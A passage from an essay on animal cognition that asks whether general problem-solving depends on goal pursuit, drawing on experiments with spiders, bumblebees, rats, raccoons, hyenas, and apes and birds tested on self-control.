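The experimenters put each spider on an island in a tray of water, surrounded by a ring-shaped atoll. The spider could set off by swimming or by leaping, and they had chosen at random which method would work. They made waves with a small scoop to help the spider across to the atoll if it used that method, or to push it back if it used the other. Spiders that reached the atoll usually used the same method for the next stretch of water, and those pushed back usually switched.

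The team later tested nine species. The seven known to trick their prey with web signals, including two species of *Portia*, solved the problem, while the other two showed no sign of solving it. Similarly, within a single *Portia* species in the Philippines, spiders from a lowland rainforest, which hunt many kinds of prey, used trial and error more than spiders from a mountain pine forest, both in webs and on the island.

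Among these related spiders, then, those that pursue goals more flexibly are also better at solving problems. Cross and colleagues suggest that success on the island is a by-product of the spiders' flexible hunting, and supporters of the coupling claim could reasonably see this as a small example of goal pursuit leading to broader ability. The island test also doesn't rely on the usual food reward.

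But the island problem is very simple, because the spider only has to switch between two movements it already knows. Changing signals in a web and changing methods in the water may also both come from a single tendency to try something else after a failure. If so, the study compared one trait in two settings, which gives little evidence about whether one ability depends on another.

(Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is a "Popperian creature", Dennett's term for an animal that tries out options in its head before it acts. The philosopher who did so much to spread the wasp story thus also supplied the vocabulary for a much more generous view of arthropods.)

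### A ball, a pit and a flower on the ceiling

Bumblebees seem better suited than *Portia* to testing whether an animal can solve problems outside its natural way of life, because they readily handle artificial objects for sugar. Most of the earlier experiments began with training or a demonstration. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* describes a 2016 study in which bees learned to pull a string for a reward, and untrained bees learned to do this from trained ones. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues showed that bees could learn to move a ball to a target, and that bees that had watched another bee fetch a distant ball often used a nearer one instead. A study described in Michigan Public's *Can insects have culture?* (2023) found that bees learn from each other how to solve puzzles.

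In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees never worked out how to open a two-step puzzle box by themselves, although some learned how from a trained bee. The first step brought no reward, so a bee had little incentive to continue.

In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues published a test in *Science* of whether bees could solve a problem without a demonstration. They modelled it on Wolfgang Köhler's experiment of more than a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes the steps:

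1. A bee explored a round chamber about 10 centimetres wide and 3 centimetres high, with a blue artificial flower on the floor that held sugar solution. A small foam ball lay nearby.
2. The ball now covered the flower, and the bee had to push it away to drink.
3. In the test, the flower was on the ceiling above one of four pits in the floor. The chamber was too low for the bee to hover and too high for it to reach the flower from the floor. The intended solution was to roll the ball into the pit under the flower and climb on top.

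Nearly three-quarters of the bees that had been through the first two steps succeeded. Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes. Bees that had learned that the flower meant sugar but had no experience with the ball did much worse, as did bees with no experience of either.

Bees that knew the flower but not the ball presumably wanted to reach the flower, but they did not know that the ball could move. They may also have been afraid of the ball, which Loukola gives as one reason for introducing it beforehand. In either case, the bees needed some experience with the objects as well as motivation.

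How new the solution was depends partly on the second step. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees had never been trained to roll the ball. But the team's *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) lists a preparatory exercise in which bees moved the ball to reach a reward. The bees had therefore learned to expect sugar after pushing a ball near something blue. They hadn't been taught the solution, though, because they pushed the ball off the flower in training and had to bring it to the flower in the test.

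That leaves a simple explanation for the first experiment. Bumblebees also roll balls without a reward, apparently for fun, so the behaviour is probably intrinsically motivated. A bee that likes rolling balls and has also had sugar for moving one might push the ball around until it happened to fall into the right pit. In Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*, Loukola himself asks whether the bees were "just playing with the balls" and succeeding by chance.

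### When the bees could not see the flower

The researchers ran three more tests to address this problem. In the first, a wall with a small opening hid the flower from the ball's starting point. The bee had to find the flower, return to the ball, move it through the opening and put it in the pit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*, 16 of 22 bees succeeded. The bees couldn't have steered towards the flower by sight from the start, although they might have glimpsed it once the ball was near the opening.

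The second test had three barriers, to make such glimpses less useful. *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) reports no significant difference between the trained bees and a control group. According to the data description, the control bees had no flower in the arena, and the team counted a success when the ball reached the final compartment. So bees with a flower to reach were not clearly better at getting the ball to that compartment than bees without one. The task may have been too hard for both groups, or bees may push balls through openings whether or not they have a reason to. The second explanation would also make the 16 successes in the previous test less impressive, especially since the data file for that test has no column for a comparison group.

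In the third test, 30 bees first saw the flower in one of two compartments, then had to move the ball into that compartment from a starting place where they could not see the flower. Twenty-three succeeded. If each bee had chosen a compartment at random, 23 or more would succeed in only about one in 380 experiments.

However, only 16 of those 23 bees took the ball directly to the correct compartment; the other seven took it to the wrong one first. The coding of the data suggests that the seven bees that failed also took the ball to the wrong compartment. If so, 16 bees took it first to the correct compartment and 14 to the wrong one, which is about what guessing would produce. The experiment would then be weak evidence that the bees remembered where the flower was while they moved the ball.

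Seven bees put the ball in a compartment where it was no use, then moved it to the other one. This may be better evidence that they were after the flower, because a bee that was only playing would have no particular reason to do this, though it might do it by accident. These bees may have kept a goal after a failed attempt and changed what they did to reach it, which is what persistent and flexible goal pursuit would look like. But this was trial and error, and Bhambore describes the bees' success as free of it.

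A very few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower without using the ball, Bhambore told Scientific American. The researchers could not count these bees as successes and left them out of the paper. But these bees are among the most interesting for the question of goal pursuit, because they ignored the ball that bees supposedly enjoy rolling and went for the flower. It would be useful to know how many there were and whether untrained bees ever did the same.

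Outside scientists were mostly enthusiastic about the study. James Nieh of the University of California San Diego noted that bumblebees do not normally move objects to make platforms. He also thought the experiment showed that the bees can remember a hidden location and move an object in relation to it. That conclusion rests mainly on the tests with the flower out of sight. Lars Chittka of Queen Mary University of London compared the bee to a person who sees that a light bulb needs changing, fetches a ladder from another room and brings it back to the right spot. Cat Hobaiter, a primatologist at the University of St Andrews, thought the study replicated similar experiments on other animals well.

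Chittka's comparison depends on the bee understanding what the ball is for, which the researchers have not yet tested. They acknowledge that they could not track the bees' gaze or posture, and that later experiments should examine how well bees understand cause and effect. Bhambore wants to offer bees several objects, only one of which would work. If a bee rolled a ball into the pit but ignored an object too flat to stand on, it would be much harder to argue that the bee simply liked pushing things.

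The experiment also did not vary how much the bees wanted the sugar. Loukola suggests that some of the bees that failed may have been unmotivated, stressed or hungry, so failure may not show a lack of ability. A devaluation test would measure the effect of motivation by linking two colours of flower to different foods, then making one food less appealing. Bees that moved the ball to get the food would move it less often for the flower whose food they no longer liked.

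However, simple explanations shouldn't be preferred by default, as Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) argue in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* They agree that simpler mechanisms can often produce flexible behaviour, but propose that evidence about a species' evolution and way of life should also count. For bumblebees, that evidence is mixed. As Loukola says, a forager benefits from finding new ways to get food because flowers come and go. But nothing in a bumblebee's natural life requires it to build a platform.

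### How many kinds of problem can a small brain solve?

Even if the bees understood the task completely, they would have solved only one kind of problem. A bumblebee that moves a ball under a flower might be unable to open a box. The existing studies are difficult to combine into evidence of one broad ability because they used different bees, objects and amounts of training.

Honey bees provide better evidence of breadth, at least in learning. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, reviews a great deal of evidence against the bee researcher Karl von Frisch's 1962 claim that a bee's brain "is not made for thinking". Honey bees can learn that two smells each bring sugar on their own but not when they come together. A bee that only added up its associations would fail, because it would expect sugar even more strongly when both smells came together. Bees can also learn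 rules such as "same", "different", "above" and "below", transfer what they have learned from one sense to another, and do very simple arithmetic.

Experimenters taught the bees these things with sugar, usually by rewarding correct choices over many visits. A brain with a million neurons can therefore learn many kinds of rule, and the bees applied some of this learning to new cases. The experiments do not show that an untrained bee would find its own solutions to equally varied problems.

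In the honey bee's brain, a single neuron called VUMmx1 responds to sugar and connects with the areas that process smells. When researchers stimulated this neuron just after a bee smelled an odour, the bee learned the odour as if it had tasted sugar. A reward signal can therefore drive learning even when the animal has obtained nothing. This matters for the coupling claim because an animal may need a signal of success in order to learn without needing any idea of the outcome it is after.

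The arthropods may also not be a fully independent case. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that these animals owe both abilities to a common ancestor. *Portia* depends on working memory when it walks away from prey it can no longer see. If the paper is right, spiders, bees and apes inherited part of what makes persistent pursuit possible from a common ancestor, so they do not count as fully separate origins of it. More elaborate skills, such as invading webs, would still have evolved separately.

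*Portia* and the digger wasps are good evidence that long, well-directed pursuit doesn't require broad intelligence. The spider can keep track of a target for many minutes, and a wasp can keep several nests supplied for days, but each does this only for a few inherited tasks. These cases don't contradict the coupling claim, which is only about broad problem-solvers, but they do mean that adding persistence to a narrow skill isn't enough to make it general.

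Bumblebee experiments come closer to testing the coupling claim, but every bee that moved the ball to a flower had first learned to want the food in it. A more informative experiment would compare bees that are equally familiar with balls, pits and barriers but differ in how much they want the food, using several unrelated problems. If the bees that wanted the food more found more kinds of solution, rather than just the same solution more often, motivation would be broadening their problem-solving as well as increasing their effort.

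## Rats, raccoons and hyenas: curiosity, persistence and reward

Nearly every animal described so far worked for food, except the octopuses and bumblebees that played, which makes it hard to separate ability from motivation. Experiments on mammals come closer to separating the two. Some test what animals learn without a food reward, and others test whether the most persistent animals solve the most problems.

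### Rats that knew the maze before they had a reason to run it

In the 1920s many psychologists believed that an animal learns a response only if a reward follows it. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested this in 1930 by sending three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze every day for 17 days and counting their wrong turns. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes the groups and their results:

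| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Wrong turns per run |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | Never | Fell slightly |
| Fed late | From day 11 | Fell slightly until day 11, then sharply, to the always-fed group's level or below |

Patrick Carroll reports in UCF Pressbooks that each group of rats began with about 30 wrong turns, and that the rats that never got food were still making more than 15 late in the experiment. The rats that first found food on day 11 improved suddenly on day 12, according to the caption to the error curves in a Macmillan textbook. The delay makes sense because they reached the food only at the end of their day 11 run.

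Tolman called this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it. The late-fed rats looked slow on day 10. Two days later they looked like the best learners in the laboratory, and the main change was that they were now rewarded with food. Tolman concluded that reward affects what an animal does more than what it learns.

A recent computer model shows how an animal could store knowledge separately from its use. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated an animal that keeps two records. The first, M(s, s′, a), is how often it can expect to visit place s′ after taking action a at place s, with later visits counting for less. The second, R(s′), is the reward at each place. The value of an action is then

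Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) · R(s′)

where the sum runs over all places s′. Suppose that at the last junction a right turn leads straight to the goal box, while a left turn leads into a dead end and costs the rat two extra steps. If each step reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth, M for the goal box is 0.9 after a right turn and 0.73 after a left turn. While the box is empty, R is zero everywhere, so both turns are worth nothing and the rat has no reason to prefer either. If the rat then finds a meal worth 5, the right turn is immediately worth 4.5 and the left turn 3.6.

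Lind's simulated ravens learned values but had no such map. In a model like Lind's, value spreads back from the food by about one step per run. In a maze with 14 junctions, like those Tolman used, value would take about two weeks of daily runs to reach the start, whereas the late-fed rats improved overnight.

The devaluation test is also a test of whether M and R are separate. If they are, making the food less appealing would lower R, and the turns that lead to the food would lose their value at once. Latent learning therefore supports both sides. It shows that animals can acquire knowledge before they have a use for it, as we would expect if the separation claim were true, but knowledge that can serve whatever the animal later wants is also half of flexible goal pursuit.

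### Was there really no reward?

Textbooks often treat the experiment as proof that animals learn without any reward. Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* and counted this among their persistent errors, along with the idea that only a mental map can explain the result.

One possible hidden reward is release from the maze, which *Tell me why* suggests was slightly rewarding for the rats that never found food. If so, the late-fed rats may already have weakly preferred the right turns, and the food merely strengthened that preference. An experiment by Karn and Munn, which Menezes and colleagues describe, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In the experiment, some rats explored a maze without food and left it from the place where food would later be. Others explored for as long but left from anywhere.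 The first group later learned fastest, so where a rat leaves the maze matters. But the second group still learned faster than rats that had never explored, including some that had only got used to being confined.

Tolman and two colleagues tested the idea of a map in a later experiment. They blocked a path that rats had learned and gave them 18 new ones, and many chose the path that led most directly towards the food. A meta-analysis of such experiments, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts. This doesn't undermine latent learning, since a rat could learn which turn follows which without a map of the maze.

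For the coupling claim, the rats' hunger is a bigger problem than either of these. Tolman and Honzik's rats had gone without food beforehand, so they may have had the goal of finding food from the first day, even when the goal box was empty.

### Raccoons that went on after the marshmallow

Hannah Griebling, Shylo Johnson and Sarah Benson-Amram reported in *Animal Behaviour* in 2026 that raccoons keep working on a puzzle after they have eaten the reward. UBC Science's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026) describes the puzzle as a box with nine ways in, including latches, sliding doors and knobs. The researchers classed each way in as easy, medium or hard. The box held one marshmallow in each 20-minute trial.

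Researchers who use such boxes normally lock each solution once the animal has found it, then see whether it finds another. Benson-Amram and Griebling (2026) explain in *The raccoon raiding your garbage bin might just be solving a puzzle* that they left every solution unlocked and expected a raccoon to take its marshmallow and stop. The raccoons often went on to open other mechanisms, although they could see and feel that no second marshmallow was inside. According to Scientific American's *Raccoons will solve puzzles just for fun*, the raccoons did this less as the mechanisms got harder, but never stopped altogether.

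The researchers call this information foraging and suggest that the raccoons were preparing for similar problems in the future. Griebling adds that they can measure only the animals' behavior, not their thoughts. At least two other explanations are possible. Opening a door had produced a marshmallow, both just then and in earlier trials, so opening doors may have become rewarding in itself, as the stone may have for the ravens. Or raccoons may simply like handling things. They use their sensitive forepaws to feel for food in streams.

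The raccoons' choice of mechanism helps a little to distinguish these explanations. An animal that enjoys moving a latch could keep moving the same one, whereas an animal that wants information should try those it hasn't opened. With easy mechanisms, the raccoons tried several and varied the order, which fits the information explanation. With harder ones, they came to rely on one dependable solution. Benson-Amram and Griebling think the raccoons were weighing curiosity against effort. But hard mechanisms also take longer to open, so an equally curious raccoon would open fewer of them in 20 minutes. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that the effort people expected did not affect how curious they were.

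The raccoons lived at a research facility in Colorado. Wild raccoons might stop sooner because they have more to lose by spending a long time on a lock.

Live Science's *Monkeying Around With Puzzles Makes Chimps Happy* describes a 2013 study of six chimpanzees at Whipsnade Zoo in England. Keepers built a maze of plumbing pipes that held two red dice and no food. The chimpanzees had to poke sticks through holes in the pipes to steer the dice into an exit chamber. At other times, the pipes held Brazil nuts, which the chimpanzees could eat. *This adorable footage shows how some animals solve puzzles purely for fun* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that they were keen to work the maze either way. Since the same pipes sometimes delivered nuts, some of the maze's appeal may have come from its association with food. Monkeys in experiments from 1950 also solved mechanical puzzles repeatedly over many days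 without a reward.

These animals are evidence against a strong form of the coupling claim, which says that a solver must want what the solution normally provides. A raccoon can find a new way into a box that contains nothing it wants. But the animals may still have had a goal. A chimpanzee may want to see the die drop out, and a raccoon may want the door open.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

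Experimenters can test more directly whether animals want information. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews a task in which an animal chooses between two options. After either choice, the animal waits perhaps ten seconds and then gets either food or nothing. One option immediately produces a signal that reveals whether food is coming, while the other produces a signal that reveals nothing. Knowing early doesn't help, because the animal can't change the outcome.

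Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer options that signal in advance whether a reward is coming. Pigeons and starlings do so even when the informative option yields only a fifth as much food. Goldfish showed no preference, and nobody has yet tested an invertebrate.

One explanation is that information is itself a reward. In macaques, the dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information, and the monkeys want information more when the outcome is more uncertain. Another explanation is that the animals like the signal for food because they associate it with the food that follows.

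This second explanation also has to assume that the animal largely ignores signals that no food is coming. Suppose food is worth 6 and comes half the time. The informative option's good signal will come to be worth 6 and its bad signal 0, which averages 3. The uninformative signal, which food follows half the time, will also be worth 3. An animal that learned equally well from the good and bad signals would therefore have no preference. But if it largely ignored the bad signal, the informative option would seem to be worth nearly 6, even if the good signal seldom came. That would explain why pigeons give up so much food for that option.

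The evidence differs between species. Pigeons do not seem to seek out signals that bring only bad news, which fits the associative explanation. Rats still preferred the informative option when no conspicuous signal announced the food, which fits the view that animals value information for its own sake. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) found evidence of both motives at once in monkeys. So at least some mammals probably value information for its own sake, but a preference for informative signals isn't enough to prove it.

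### Nine hyenas out of sixty-two

Curiosity may lead an animal to a problem, but the animal also has to keep trying to solve it. Benson-Amram and Holekamp (2012), in *Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas*, measured persistence in two clans in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. They left a steel cage containing about 2 kilograms of raw meat near a hyena and watched from a vehicle. The hyena could see and smell the meat but had to slide a bolt sideways and swing open a door to reach it.

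In 417 trials with 62 hyenas, only nine animals ever opened the box. The researchers compared them with the rest on three measures from each hyena's first trial:

| Measure | What the researchers recorded | Link with ever opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Time spent working on the box | Positive but not significant (p = 0.16) |
| Variety | How many of five kinds of action the hyena tried, such as biting, digging or flipping the box | Positive (p = 0.031) |
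| Boldness | How soon the hyena touched the box after coming within 5 metres | Positive (p = 0.042) |

The analysis of variety took working time into account, so hyenas that tried more things did not succeed just because they worked longer. With only nine successful animals, the study could easily have missed a real effect of persistence, and Benson-Amram and Holekamp still describe persistence as a major attribute of the successful hyenas.

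Young hyenas worked longer than adults, tried more kinds of action and were much bolder, but they opened the box no more often. It weighed over 35 kilograms with the meat inside, and the researchers suspect that some of the young were too weak or clumsy to open it. If so, their physical limits may have hidden a real benefit of exploring more.

### Time, variety and understanding

An animal can solve a puzzle by making many attempts, by trying different actions, or by understanding what would work. A hyena that only bites the bars will never slide the bolt, however long it keeps trying. Psychologists call this repetition perseveration. The hyenas that failed worked for an average of nearly four and a half minutes in their first trial, and their behaviour changed little in later trials.

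An animal that varies its actions can solve a problem without understanding it. If one of five actions opens the box, an animal that tries all five will find it, even in a random order. *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos* notes that animals in general can solve new problems without grasping cause and effect, by combining exploration with basic processes such as memory and associative learning.

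The successful hyenas seem to have learned by trial and error. Benson-Amram and Holekamp drew this conclusion because the hyenas improved gradually and unevenly after their first success, though they did open the box faster and with fewer irrelevant actions. Hyenas that had seen another open the box were no more successful than the others. A better test of understanding would change how the bolt works once the animal has mastered it. An animal that understood the bolt would adapt its movements instead of repeating the ones it had learned.

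Whether persistence or variety matters more seems to depend on the species and the task. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin’s finches* found that more persistent birds were more innovative, while a measure of flexible switching between techniques was not linked to innovation. In their review *Innovation and problem solving*, Griffin and Guez (2014) proposed that motor diversity, the range of movements an animal tries, matters more than researchers had thought. They also concluded that puzzle tests are a valid way to study innovation because solving puzzles and innovating involve much the same mechanisms. The puzzles are therefore a fair measure of how often animals find new solutions, but they don't measure how well the animals understand those solutions.

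This research supports the idea behind the coupling claim that a solver has to change its approach when it fails. It gives less support to the idea that the solver must hold the outcome in mind, because a hyena with a strong urge to try every possible action on a strange object would eventually open the box even if it had no such outcome in mind.

There is also some evidence against a close link with self-control. Cuttlefish that waited longer for a shrimp also learned faster. But in a comparison of songbirds and their relatives, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that success on puzzles was related to how innovative a species is in the wild, while self-control and learning speed were not. The study measured self-control as resisting a response, which is only one part of holding to a goal, so the result narrows the coupling claim more than it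 refutes it.

### When motivation looks like intelligence

Suppose that any animal has a one-in-ten chance of opening a latch in each minute it tries. An animal that gives up after 5 minutes will succeed 41 per cent of the time, and one that keeps trying for up to 20 minutes will succeed 88 per cent of the time. A researcher who counted only successes would conclude that the second animal was about twice as good at solving problems, although the two differ only in how long they are willing to try.

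Fear can have the same effect. In *Characterizing innovators*, chickadees that explored more were more likely to pull a lever for food. But they did not touch it more often, so they may have been quicker only because they approached it sooner. Timing began at the start of the trial, so a nervous bird used up its time before it touched anything.

Benson-Amram and Holekamp compare their hyenas with wild vervet monkeys that had to open a box of fruit. In groups that rarely met people, 2 of 30 monkeys succeeded, compared with 15 of 23 in groups that often met people. The monkeys that had more contact with people may have learned how human objects work, or they may just have been less afraid of the box, and the success rates don't show which.

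Researchers can account for some of this by dividing successes by the time an animal spends touching the puzzle, which corrects for late starts and early exits. This measure still favors an excited animal that makes more attempts per minute. Hunger is harder to account for. Among the hyenas, body condition had no effect on success, but a hyena that looks well fed may still be hungry when it is tested. The study of Darwin's finches also found no effect of motivation on innovation, measuring motivation by how often birds refused to take part. It cites a review that found no consistent effect across studies and attributed this to the many ways researchers measure motivation.

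In the songbird study, shyness and fear of new things could not by themselves explain the differences between species in puzzle-solving, and brain size predicted success. But within a species, persistent animals will tend to look clever on a test that rewards persistence. This would produce the correlation that the coupling claim predicts even if goal pursuit contributed nothing to the animals' ability.

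### Is curiosity a goal?

Supporters of the separation claim can describe curiosity as learning without a goal. The rat walks through the maze because new places attract it, much as a noise makes it turn its head, and it remembers what it finds. It doesn't need to want knowledge to do this, just as a jay doesn't need to expect a meal to store food. The rat can use this knowledge later, when it wants something.

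Supporters of the coupling claim can reply that the rat was pursuing information. Some mammals give up rewards for information, and monkeys want it more when they are more uncertain, which is how animals treat things they value. *To know or not to know?* describes a further proposal from cognitive psychology, that the aim of curiosity is to learn as fast as possible and so build a more accurate model of the world. If this is right, latent learning and the raccoons' behaviour do not count against the coupling claim, because the animals had a goal even when the box was empty.

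This reply would make the coupling claim impossible to test. If every animal that explores is pursuing information, no animal could ever learn something without a goal. Research on curiosity already has the same problem of circularity. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* points out that researchers often treat exploration in animals as a sign of curiosity, which makes it difficult to test whether curiosity causes exploration.

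The proposal about learning speed at least makes a testable prediction. An animal that seeks to learn as fast as possible should spend its time on latches it is getting better at opening, and lose interest in those it has mastered or is making no progress on. If it simply enjoyed latches, it would have no reason to divide its time this way.

A devaluation test for information would be more decisive. No study described here has run one, but it could use well-fed rats and boxes that never contain food:

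1. A rat learns that pressing a lever opens a shutter on one box and that pulling a chain opens a shutter on another. Each box holds an object, and a tone sounds whenever the experimenter puts in a new one.
2. Before the test, the rat gets a long look at the object in the lever's box without having to press anything.
3. The rat then has both the lever and the chain, but the shutters stay closed, just as neither action produces food in the usual test.

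A rat that presses the lever to find out what is in the box should now prefer the chain, while a rat that presses because it likes pressing should use both as before. A preference for the chain could still have a simpler cause, since the long look may have made everything connected with the first box dull. To test this, a second group of rats would get the same long look and then hear the tone that signals something new in the box. Rats that want information should go back to the lever, but rats that are bored with it should not.

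Even a clear success would show only that information can be a goal, not that problem-solving depends on having that goal. To test whether it does, experimenters would have to let animals explore freely, separate those that pass the test from those that fail, and later give both groups several unrelated puzzles. If the coupling claim is right, the animals that passed should solve more kinds of puzzle. If the animals that failed did just as well after exploring for the same amount of time, supporters of the claim could no longer explain those animals' exploration as the pursuit of information. The later puzzles would still need a reward, as Tolman's maze did, because otherwise an animal might know the solution and never show it. The experiment could therefore test whether problem-solving ability needs goals to develop, but not whether an animal could use that ability without wanting anything.

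## What the animal cases have in common and where they differ

The lineages differ in how many kinds of problem they solve and in how closely researchers have studied their goals. The table compares them on general intelligence and flexible goal pursuit.

| Lineage | Breadth of problem-solving | Flexible goal pursuit | Persistent goal pursuit | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Wide: tools, quantities, causes, social tasks | One reshaped a tool that failed; no devaluation test in the planning studies | Brought tools back after up to 14 hours | Few animals; learned values may explain much of the planning |
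| Crow family | Wide in ravens, mixed in jays | Jays passed a devaluation test; crows matched tools to remembered devices | Ravens chose well for use 17 hours later | Very few birds; some results did not replicate |
| Rats | Mostly mazes and levers | Passed the devaluation test many times | Hard to tell from habit | Best controlled of all |
| Raccoons and hyenas | Mechanical puzzles | Varied their actions; no devaluation test | Raccoons went on after eating the reward | One main study of each |
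| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Mostly getting at food and avoiding predators | No devaluation test | Cuttlefish waited up to 130 seconds | Few animals; the controlled work is mostly on cuttlefish |
| *Portia* spiders and digger wasps | Narrow | Changed methods after failure; no devaluation test | Minutes in *Portia*, days in wasps | Large samples for *Portia*'s detours |
| Bees | Many trained rules, few unaided solutions | No devaluation test | A few bumblebees moved a misplaced ball again | One recent study, with mixed controls |

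The gaps in the column on flexible pursuit mostly reflect which experiments researchers have run. Rats have the best record because psychologists have given them the devaluation test for over forty years. Apes might do just as well on it. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the lineages on both abilities and look for a correlation.

Further experiments could fill those gaps, but they can't provide an animal without goals. To find out whether general problem-solving needs goals, we would like to compare animals that have goals with animals that have none. The second group doesn't exist, because an animal that sought nothing would soon starve. We therefore can't look there for a broad problem-solver that pursues nothing, the one case that could refute the coupling claim outright.

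### How much five lineages count for

Suppose that five independently evolved lineages of good problem-solvers all pursue goals. This result is certain if the coupling claim is true. If the separation claim is true and each lineage has an even chance of pursuing goals, the probability is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. The finding would therefore favour the coupling claim by 32 to 1.

That figure depends entirely on what we assume about the separation claim:

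| Assumption under the separation claim | Chance that all five pursue goals | Ratio in favour of coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent origins, each with a chance of 1/2 | 3% | 32 to 1 |
| Three independent origins, each with a chance of 1/2 | 12.5% | 8 to 1 |
| Five independent origins, each with a chance of 95% | 77% | 1.3 to 1 |
| The common ancestor already pursued goals, and all five inherited this | 100% | 1 to 1 |

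Even a small chance of common inheritance greatly weakens the evidence against the separation claim. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the ancestor already pursued goals, and that otherwise each of the five lineages had an independent 50 per cent chance of evolving goal pursuit. Under the separation claim, the probability of the finding is then about 13 per cent, and the likelihood ratio against the claim falls from 32 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

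We can't give a devaluation test to an animal that died out over 550 million years ago, so we can't be sure which assumption is right. But the first row is the least plausible. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Robert Barton and Louise Barrett count three lineages that independently evolved complex, centralised brains: chordates (which include all vertebrates), cephalopods and arthropods. On that count, apes, crows and rats belong to a single case. Barton and Barrett add that complex movement evolved in the same three lineages. An animal that moves in complex ways presumably needs something to steer it towards food and away from danger, whether or not it is clever, which is another reason to expect goal pursuit in all three lineages even if the separation claim is true.

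Independent origins are also hard to count. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, stress the difference between convergent and parallel evolution. Similar pressures may have produced similar minds from different starting points, or the lineages may have built separately on structures inherited from a common ancestor. Dolphins and apes, for example, last shared an ancestor about 94 million years ago, and crows and parrots about 96 million years ago. If an inherited structure made cleverness likely in both lineages, the pair is weaker evidence than two independent cases.

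That leaves differences in degree. If the coupling claim is right, species and individuals that are better at one ability should tend to be better at the other.

### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

The largest attempt to compare species, MacLean and colleagues' *The evolution of self-control* (2014), tested 567 animals of 36 species on two short self-control tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal, which can now see the food, has to go round to an end without first bumping into the front. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another and has to search there.

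Great apes did best, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score. This appears to support the coupling claim, since the animals with the largest brains and the widest abilities also had the most restraint.

However, only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to the genus that includes ravens and crows. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table compares their results with some of the earlier ones.

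| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Dog | 79% | 87 |
| Western scrub-jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Ravens do as well as chimpanzees on tests of restraint, although their brains are about one twenty-fifth the size. Among the ten bird species, those with larger brains tended to score better, but brain size clearly doesn't predict restraint across all animals. Ravens and apes also do well on broad sets of problems, so restraint and breadth occur together in two distantly related groups.

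It is less clear that the task measures restraint. Some of the crows' few errors came from nudging the tube or apparently exploring how it was attached. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved significantly over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about transparent surfaces. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had been familiar with such surfaces since they were young. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) found that domestic cats could match the apes too, but succeeded less often when the tube was smaller, a change that presumably does not affect their self-control.

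The A-not-B results are weaker still. Each animal had a single trial with three containers in a row. Kabadayi and colleagues understand that a search under the middle container counted as a failure of restraint, although the animal had never found food there and so had no habit to resist. New Caledonian crows did better on the task after training in following human hands, which suggests that some failures are failures of attention. A later analysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argues from the same data that only monkeys and apes can hold back a habitual response, since no other group beat chance. That conclusion seems too strong given one trial per animal and so few bird species.

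The term “self-control” is also a problem. Beran (2015) objects in *The comparative science of “self-control”* that the two tasks assess only one form of inhibition. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a better one later, and neither task offers that choice. A dog that bumps its nose on the plastic wants the food as much as a raven that walks round to the end. The dog fails to hold back a movement for a second or two, which is very different from failing to stick to a goal.

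A pattern found across species can reverse within one. MacLean's team found that species with more varied diets showed more restraint, particularly among primates. But *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that pheasants that did poorly on similar tasks had more varied diets.

### Animals that wait longer and score higher

Tests of waiting come closer to measuring persistent goal pursuit. In *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, Beran and Hopkins (2018) gave 40 chimpanzees a task that measures whether an animal chooses a larger, later reward and whether it can keep waiting after making that choice. The chimpanzees that did better on this task also did better on a set of intelligence tests.

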